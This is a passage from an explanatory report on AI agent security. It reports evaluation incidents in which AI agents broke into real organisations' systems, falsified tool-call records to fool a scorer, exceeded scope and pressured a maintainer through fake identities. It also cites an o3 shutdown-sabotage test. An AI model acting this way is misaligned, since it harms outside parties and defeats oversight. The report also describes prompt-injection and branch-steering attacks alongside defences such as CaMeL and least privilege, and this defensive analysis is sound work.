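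Some agents refused, and one described the attack as clearly unethical. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after a different agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". The same weakness lets a hijacked agent misdirect other agents, but here no outsider had hijacked the agent that posted "GO".

These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. There was so much text that they left a large part of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool-call records that agents had falsified. The ones they found were small, obvious tests that were part of the effort to fool the scorer.

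Still, the basic events are well documented, and they show that capable agents can mount a large, coordinated intrusion without any person directing them. They don't show how often a customer's agent would do anything similar, because these agents were running hacking exercises without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the production version of ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If agents did this in 10% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one run in 1,000.

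### Anthropic's three organisations, and a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six test runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In each run, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's machine. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left the connection open.

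The three models behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5**, a model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for Python programs. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
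- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This ratio is a poor estimate of how often such incidents happen, because the denominator counts runs that might have had internet access and the search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

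Anthropic's explanation of the incidents has changed a lot since July, though the facts have changed little. At first it judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was simulated. In September it withdrew this reading and said that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

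The new explanation rests partly on experiments. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm in its reasoning, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool results to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system.

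Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented much of the damage. The internal model's decision to stop looks less impressive when tested the same way, because the model continued the attack in most of the replays.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem the same month, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an exercise in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

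In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

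| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 43 runs is 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belong to a single line of activity. The 44 runs with no incidents also don't rule out a true rate of 6%, which would produce that result about one time in 15 even if all the runs were independent.

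AISI and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 often continued even when AISI told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe.

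The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point. If one run in 50 reaches it, the overall rate is below 2%. The comparison between models is more informative, because all four started from the same situation and one attacked far more often than the others. But Mythos 5 produced the transcript up to that point, so the other models were continuing work they might never have begun.

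### Misalignment, misconfiguration or both

The conditions differed enough between the cases to help separate the explanations.

| Case | Access to real systems | Instructions on scope | Was the task possible as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Direct access to live data | Make no changes | Not a test |
| OpenAI | Closed, but agents broke through | Use only the intended flaw | Not for many tasks |
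| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | None on which systems to attack | Not always |
| AISI | Open on purpose | No instruction to leave outsiders alone | Yes, but some prompts implied otherwise |

Misconfiguration best explains Anthropic's case. The prompts were wrong about one important point and omitted another, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Misconfiguration is a much less convincing explanation for the Hugging Face case, where the connection was closed and the instructions were clear. It also doesn't fully explain AISI's results, because in some runs the agent went outside the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

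A simple estimate of the chance of harm multiplies the chance that a path to real systems is open by the chance that the agent takes it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If one test in 100 has an open path, using the newer models reduces the risk from about 0.8% to 0.3%, while closing the path reduces it to zero, which makes the incidents look like a network engineering problem.

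But the calculation treats the two probabilities as separate, and the Hugging Face intrusion shows why they may not be. The agents found the flaws and opened the path themselves. The more capable and persistent the model, the less an engineer can assume that a path will stay closed. Misalignment and weak containment then both contribute to the failure, and it makes little sense to argue about which one was responsible.

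"Misaligned" can also mean different things. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, but they were willing to do harm to complete it. Some agents in the Hugging Face transcripts behaved more strangely, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the task because the results would help the others cheat. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. These agents had moved away from their original assignment, although the group's purpose was still to pass the test.

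It is less clear how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated in their own models. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. It suspects that the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the rate of biased reasoning did not rise over its training runs.

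The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR's work with Redwood at OpenAI excluded these questions. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Its November report on Anthropic is separate and covers the speed of AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

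Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins like these, since the tests consisted of hacking tasks and left out the usual safeguards. Lemkin, however, had only asked for an application. To estimate the risk in ordinary work, someone would have to count scope violations across a known number of everyday sessions, including harmless violations that nobody reports. Until then, the shop's owner can't reliably estimate how often the refund agent will exceed its scope, but can still limit what it can reach.

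## Limiting the damage an agent can do

Training and detectors make a model harder to fool. Engineers can also assume that someone will eventually fool it, or that it will make a serious mistake on its own, and limit the damage it can do. Banks take both approaches with tellers, training them to spot forged cheques and limiting the cash in each drawer.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in application security because attackers can keep trying. But if a refund tool's code correctly blocks payments above €50, an undetected attack can cost the shop at most €50 per call, whatever the model outputs.

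In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they look for more limited agents that are still useful.

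### CaMeL: plan first, read later

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent's work between a model that plans and a model that reads.

Suppose the shop's owner tells an office assistant to find the courier's address in the courier's last email and send today's damage list there. A CaMeL system would handle the request in five steps.

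1. A privileged model receives the owner's request and a description of the tools, but none of the shop's emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = get_last_email(sender="courier")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", mail)
damages = read_damage_list("today")
send_email(recipient=address, body=damages)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model never sees the courier's email, so nothing in that email can add a fifth line to the program.
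3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model can only return a value of the expected type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address inherits the label of the email it came from.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function that someone wrote in advance) checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient, and the system could ask the owner about any other address.

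The labels fix a flaw in the dual LLM pattern. A hidden instruction in the courier's email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and without labels the program would run as planned and send the list to the attacker. With labels, the policy can block the call because the address came from an email, not from the owner's contacts.

In the June 2025 revision of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%, the figure from the first version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper.

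### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only make tool calls allowed by a program written from trusted input. Its policies add protection for the data passed to those calls.

Untrusted text can still change the content of a planned action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

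An attacker can also influence which of the planned branches the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for such agents often include a branch for closing cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and when the agent clicked on it, the attacker's website opened.

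CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe, so it offers little protection if the user pastes in hostile text. It also does little about the privileged model's mistakes. If that model misunderstands a request and writes a line that deletes the live database, the program still has control-flow integrity. CaMeL would not have saved Lemkin's data unless someone had written a policy against deleting it.

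Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's labelling. The first comes from a line that the program skips. In a simplified version, a variable called *rich* starts as true, and the program sets it to false only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks *rich* as secret only when that line runs. If the balance is high, the line never runs and *rich* stays public, so a later line can send an email whenever *rich* is true. Anyone who receives the email learns that the balance is high.

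The second leak arises because software outside the interpreter reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one yes-or-no fact. Twenty such facts are enough to identify a balance of up to about a million euros. These leaks are probably hard to exploit in practice, because an outsider can't write the necessary code into a plan made from the user's request alone, but they show that CaMeL's labels don't prove that a program leaks nothing.

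Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and proved its information-flow guarantee in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL's policies were switched off.

### Several agents, and checks before the first step

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team of agents can be insecure even if each one uses CaMeL.

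They asked a three-agent team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents safely handled this text as data. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats every request as trusted, so it added a line to its program that emailed the data to the attacker.

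Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the planner can't read. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.0% result is weaker evidence for multi-CaMeL than the argument from its design, because no attack in the benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

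CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long task may fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before any tool runs. For example, a company might require its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. *CaMeLoT* converts the plan into a map of possible paths and looks for one that disconnects a computer without approval. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planner so it can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

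### Simpler designs

Many agents don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, with CaMeL as an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request |
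| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the planner handles the results without seeing them | Change a value, such as an address |
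| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change values, unless policies block their use |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, but not the reply |

The third pattern suits an agent that collects invoices from a folder. A separate model classifies each file as an invoice or not, and the system sends the files classified as invoices to the accountant. An attacker could trick a model into approving a fake, but could achieve the same by putting a convincing fake invoice in the folder.

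### Permissions and identity

All six patterns control how text moves through the agent. Least privilege limits the tools by giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage whether a bad tool call comes from an attacker or from the model's own mistake. For example, Replit separated development databases from live ones.

A limit should be built into the tool or the service behind it, because an instruction in a prompt doesn't restrict what the agent can do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

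The drawback of least privilege is that someone has to work out in advance what the task requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and if they are too broad, they protect very little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still do more than the task requires. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. Blocking one route therefore does little if the agent's credentials allow another.

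Permissions are easier to control if the agent has its own identity, meaning its own account and credentials that expire quickly. The shop can then give the agent fewer rights than the clerk has, revoke them without locking the clerk out, and see in the log which actions were the agent's. Short-lived, narrow credentials also limit the damage if one leaks to another agent, like the GitHub token in Sotiropoulos's example. However, separate identities mean many more accounts to manage, and standards for agent identity are unfinished. They also don't solve the confused deputy problem, because a hijacked agent still has valid credentials.

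### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives a program only the files and network connections it needs. It is particularly useful for agents that run code, because it can keep a malicious script away from the rest of a company's systems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox need not make a data-analysis agent less useful.

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. Tallam and Miller give the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can make the agent send secrets in a plausible message. Similarly, an agent that analyses a confidential database can leak the data through a chart.

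Sandboxes also fail when someone configures them wrongly, as in Anthropic's tests, or when an agent finds a flaw in them, as OpenAI's agents did. Coding agents are hard to isolate because they often need to download packages, and each connection opened for this is a possible way out of the sandbox.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an injection only if the agent can access private data, reads text the attacker controls and can send information out. Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta in June 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The refund agent has all three because it can access the order database, reads incoming mail and can send mail.

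*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) also covers Meta's broader Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule also covers harm such as a false refund, where no data leaves the shop.

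Such rules are easy to explain and to check at a design meeting. But they restrict agents such as mail assistants, which need all three properties to answer ordinary emails. They can also fail when designers overlook an outward channel, such as the image addresses in an assistant's replies. Memory can defeat the rules too. If an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday, saves a note, and reads private files on Tuesday, it has combined the two.

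### Human approval

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. In principle, this can stop almost any harm, including kinds nobody planned for, but only if the person notices the problem.

Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or adding $12 travel insurance.

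People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven actions. Excluding a harmless call to the airport, which 88% approved, the rate was still about 32%. Over a third let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and the same share let it read their bank transactions.

Two alternatives did no better. In one, a model reviewed each action first and passed the doubtful ones to the user. It flagged all seven, but users approved 46% of them. In the other, users set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. The rules blocked about 40% of such actions overall, compared with 60% when users reviewed every action individually.

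Participants in the study had no real money or messages at stake, and some may simply have wanted the insurance. Recruitment for the group with standing rules was not fully random. The study is still better evidence than approval rates from real products, because Yan decided beforehand which actions went beyond the task.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests, according to Anthropic data cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they may be replacing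 approvals with another kind of supervision.

Approval failures also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

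Asking a human reviewer to approve more of an agent's actions can let more harmful ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewers who tire. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them harmful. If it asks about only the 20 riskiest, which include three of the harmful ones, an alert reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions will stop 2.7 a day on average. If it asks about all 200 and the tired reviewer catches only half of the harmful ones, the average falls to two.

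Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action can look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before it. One remedy is for the user to approve a whole plan at once, which is one of several forms of approval that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. This works well with CaMeL, where untrusted text can't add steps to the plan after the user has approved it.

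### Rollback

Lemkin got his database back, which made the deletion far less serious. Rollback means restoring an earlier state from a backup or a log of changes. It works against both mistakes and attacks without anyone having to predict the cause.

Rollback requires storage and sometimes discards legitimate work. If a shop restores last night's order database at noon, it loses the morning's orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere. Rollback also fails if the agent can delete the backups, or if false records go unnoticed for longer than the shop keeps its backups. And it can't recall an email or make a leaked customer list secret again.

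A delay can help when an action is hard to reverse. The shop could hold each refund for a day so that a clerk can cancel it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help people focus on the ones that aren't.

### The refund agent with two limits

The shop could combine a fixed plan with least privilege. Because customers are outsiders, the trusted request here is the shop's own refund policy.

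Under the fixed plan, a quarantined model reads each email and fills in a form with the order number, the problem and the remedy the customer wants. Ordinary software then looks up the order, applies the policy and sends a standard reply. Under least privilege, the lookup tool returns only orders that belong to the logged-in customer. The refund tool pays only to the original payment card, once per order and never more than the price, and refunds above €50 need a clerk's approval.

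An email that asks for the customer database now achieves nothing, because no step reads more than one order or sends free text. Instructions in a delivery note can't redirect a refund to a stranger either. But several attacks remain possible:

- A customer can claim that an undamaged kettle arrived cracked and receive €38. A hidden instruction could make the quarantined model report the same damage, but it gains him nothing that a plain lie wouldn't.
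- Someone with 30 real orders can make 30 false claims and collect €1,140, with every refund below the approval limit. The shop needs a separate limit per customer.
- Anyone can send thousands of emails to use up the budget for model calls.
- An attacker who takes over a customer's account can read that customer's orders, although any refund still goes to the customer's card.

The agent can still make mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order from the same customer. If all ten of the month's fraud attempts succeeded, the shop would lose at most €500 without a clerk's involvement. That limit depends on the number of attempts, but not on how well the model resists injection.

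If the owner wants a model to write personal replies, some of the risk returns. A prankster could trick the agent into writing something embarrassing, then publish a screenshot. Removing the customer's email from the prompt before the model writes the reply would make this harder.

### The cost in usefulness

An agent with so few powers could be little more useful than a web form. Several teams have measured how much CaMeL's restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness.

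| Test | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues | 77%, compared with 84% without CaMeL |
| AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues | Switching on the data policies halves completion |
| Industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 21.6 points lower on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Computer use, Foerster and colleagues | Keeps at most 57% of the performance of leading models |

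*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a much worse result for CaMeL on AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their own test setup, which may explain part of the gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to handle results it never receives. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another competing defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than simple prompts and filters.

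Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after it had read a result, when the plan was already fixed. The problem is worst in computer use, where almost every click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

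The objection is therefore strongest for general assistants, whose users often want them to read something and then decide what to do. It is much weaker for routine work. The refund agent follows the same few steps for nearly every email, and a clerk can handle the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss even for a mail and calendar assistant, because its sequence of actions rarely needs to depend on what outsiders write.

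## Whether agent security is a separate discipline

The refund agent's €50 limit is ordinary software engineering. The limit is needed because a stranger's text can change what a model outputs, an idea that comes from adversarial machine learning. Agent security could therefore be a discipline of its own, or just a combination of two older ones, software engineering and adversarial machine learning.

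Whether agent security is a separate discipline can mean whether agents raise problems that can't be stated or solved with the older fields' methods, or whether a company should give agent security its own staff and rules. The two questions can have different answers. Cryptography, for example, is clearly a subject of its own, but few companies have a cryptography department.

### What the US government asked about

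When NIST asked the public about agent security in January 2026, it had to decide what the subject included. It set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and concentrated on new risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system. It named three classes:

- Attacks through data, either during training (poisoning) or in use (such as indirect prompt injection). A delivery note with hidden instructions belongs here.
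- Models with backdoors that someone planted on purpose. The shop might download a free model whose maker trained it to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase.
- Uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. An agent that closes complaints without handling them, because its owner counts open complaints, belongs here.

Only the harm done by uncompromised models falls outside adversarial machine learning.

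The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. NIST excluded general advice on generative AI unless it bore directly on agent security. It also excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the request covered a thief who tricks the shop's agent but not one who uses his own agent to break into the shop.

These limits keep the subject manageable, but they leave a gap. The OpenClaw flaw that let an attacker run code after one click did not depend on the model's behavior, so it would count as an ordinary software risk. Yet an attacker who exploits it may gain access to everything the agent can reach. Li and colleagues use this case to argue that analysts must also examine the changes engineers make to a system to accommodate an agent.

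NIST left open whether agent security is a separate discipline. It asked which threats are unique to agents, where existing cybersecurity practice might not suit agents, and whether fields outside AI and cybersecurity could help.

### Agents as another target for adversarial machine learning

Vassilev and colleagues discuss agents in their chapter on attacks against generative AI. By their reasoning, an agent is a new setting for known attacks, because it relies on a generative model to plan and carry out its actions, and many attacks on such models also work on agents. They add that an agent's tools increase the possible damage.

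In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026) extend the theory of adversarial machine learning to agents. They divide an agent into perceptual, cognitive and executive layers and argue that errors can pass from one layer to the next. For example, a customer could alter a photo of an undamaged kettle so that the model detects a crack. The agent would then conclude that the policy requires a refund, and pay it. They also treat robustness as a property of the agent's interaction with its surroundings over time, an idea they take from control theory, the study of systems that respond to feedback.

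Time matters because errors can accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes a 50-step task without any error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while a test of single outputs would show 99% accuracy. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent may notice a mistake and repair it or may build on it. A theory of feedback would have to predict which of these it will do.

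Radanliev and colleagues don't test this part of their theory. Their experiments apply only two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, to two image classifiers that have no tools or memory. The results confirm that larger changes to an image cause more errors, which researchers already knew. They acknowledge that their account of the higher-level threats to agents is conceptual.

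They also searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, and found 973 records on adversarial attacks on artificial intelligence but only 101 on adversarial attacks on agentic AI. The second count is probably too low, because "agentic AI" is a recent term and a paper on prompt injection may not use it.

A more basic difficulty is that their framework includes goal misalignment, which can occur without an attacker. Researchers could broaden the term "adversarial machine learning" to cover it, but the field's main tools would still assume an attacker.

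Adversarial machine learning also has a discouraging record on defence. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to NIST from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, quotes Nicholas Carlini's remark that researchers in the field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere". Hayum, Egan and Withers are more hopeful about the methods that have made chatbots resist jailbreaks. For example, nobody found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's newer classifiers in 1,700 hours of testing, and the classifiers required only about 1% more computation.

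Those methods may be hard to apply to agents. The classifiers screen for content that is dangerous no matter who asks for it, such as instructions for making a weapon, but whether a refund is harmful depends on the order and the policy.

### What NIST's taxonomy leaves to others

Vassilev and colleagues don't claim that adversarial machine learning is enough to secure an agent. Their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide whether to develop or use AI systems. A shop owner considering an agent, for example, must judge whether the clerk's time it saves is worth the remaining risk.

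That decision is harder than with some other security technologies. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that developers adopt many defences only because they appear to work. A new attack can therefore make an earlier measured success rate useless for the decision. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that organisations that trust models with high-stakes decisions may need measures beyond adversarial testing. The limit on refunds is one such measure.

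They also say that securing AI systems will require both defences from adversarial machine learning and established practices for writing secure software. They leave open whether it will also require something from neither field. Their chapter on generative AI is a reasonable place to classify attacks on agents, but this doesn't mean that machine learning researchers should be solely responsible for securing agents.

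### Whether the threats differ in kind

The Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from advanced AI, takes a stronger view. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) argues that threats to agents differ in kind from threats to traditional software. Someone could accept this and still regard agent security as a branch of adversarial machine learning, because the comparison is only with traditional software.

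Mallah lists five categories of threat, but most have clear precedents:

- He says that indirect prompt injection has no counterpart in conventional security. But attackers were typing database commands into search boxes long before language models existed.
- An agent with access to mail, files and payments can do enormous damage if someone takes it over. So can a system administrator's account.
- Agents often hold credentials that never expire and give access to too much. Mallah himself calls this a basic design failure.
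- Groups of agents can produce results that nobody intended. Hayum and colleagues give an earlier example, the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a loss of nearly $1 trillion in US share values within 15 minutes.

The fifth category, which Mallah calls the synthetic insider threat, is more convincing. An agent with legitimate access could gradually collect data and credentials through individually permitted steps, with no colleagues to notice a change in its behaviour. Mallah mainly argues that the same abilities that let an agent navigate a complex organisation also let it get around the organisation's monitoring. It might also behave well whenever it detects a test.

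The evidence for this is still incomplete. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The tests were staged and used a 2025 model, and resisting a shutdown is quite different from a long, concealed campaign. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a closer match because some of them falsified records, although the known falsifications were small and obvious.

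Even where a threat has a precedent, the old remedy may not work. The fix for SQL injection, for example, has no equivalent in current language models. This is a better argument for treating agents differently than the claim that the threats are new.

Mallah accepts that several established principles still apply, including least privilege, layered defences and zero trust, which means checking every request even if it comes from inside the network. He wants NIST to extend its frameworks to agents because he sees three gaps in them. The frameworks rely on a fixed attack surface and predictable outputs, they don't settle conflicts of authority, and they don't cover the combined behaviour of several agents.

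The problem of authority could easily arise at the shop. Suppose the owner's policy forbids refunds after 30 days, a clerk tells the agent to make an exception, and a second agent reports that the owner has agreed. Ordinary access rules determine who may use the refund tool, but not which of these instructions the agent should follow.

### Old questions without the old boundary

Hayum and colleagues take a middle position. They say that many of the questions are familiar to anyone deploying software, such as how to secure inputs, monitor actions and control access. The difference is that an agent interprets its inputs and chooses its own actions, so an organisation has to trust its judgement as well as its execution.

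The difference is clearest when a flaw needs fixing. If the refund tool accepts a negative amount, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and test the correction. A developer whose model follows instructions in a delivery note has no such line to correct. The developer can retrain the model, but Hayum and colleagues note that it is hard to confirm that the fix works in other contexts. A new test might show only that the model resists that particular note.

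Li and colleagues trace the problem to the basic design of digital computers, which store code and data in the same memory. Many security flaws arise because an attacker may be able to get a computer to run data as code. On desktop computers, engineers mostly trusted the programs and guarded them against hostile data. Phones had to run apps from unknown developers, so engineers isolated the apps and made them ask for permissions.

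Plain text acts as code in an agent because it steers which tools the agent calls, and some of that text doesn't exist until the agent is running. Li and colleagues call agents the latest and perhaps most severe case of a recurring problem, which supports both the view that the problem is old and the view that it needs new solutions.

A web browser keeps websites apart so that a malicious page can't read someone's bank balance in another tab. When information does move between sites, it's usually because a person copied it, and the design relies on that person to judge the risk. An agent that controls the browser can copy the balance itself, so keeping the sites apart no longer provides the same protection, even though the browser still works as designed.

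### The fields side by side

| | Adversarial machine learning | Software security | Agent security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | A model's outputs, parameters and training data | Programs, accounts and stored data | Everything the agent can reach, including outsiders' systems |
| Is an attacker required? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Unit of failure | A wrong output or a leaked record | A flaw in code or configuration | A trajectory, sometimes across several agents |
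| Guarantee sought | No permitted change to the input alters the answer, or no single record has much influence | Code enforces a rule whatever the input | Code limits the actions whatever the model outputs, and tests estimate the remaining risk |
| Skills needed | Statistics, optimisation, model training | Programming, networks, access control | Both sets, plus knowledge of the work the agent does |
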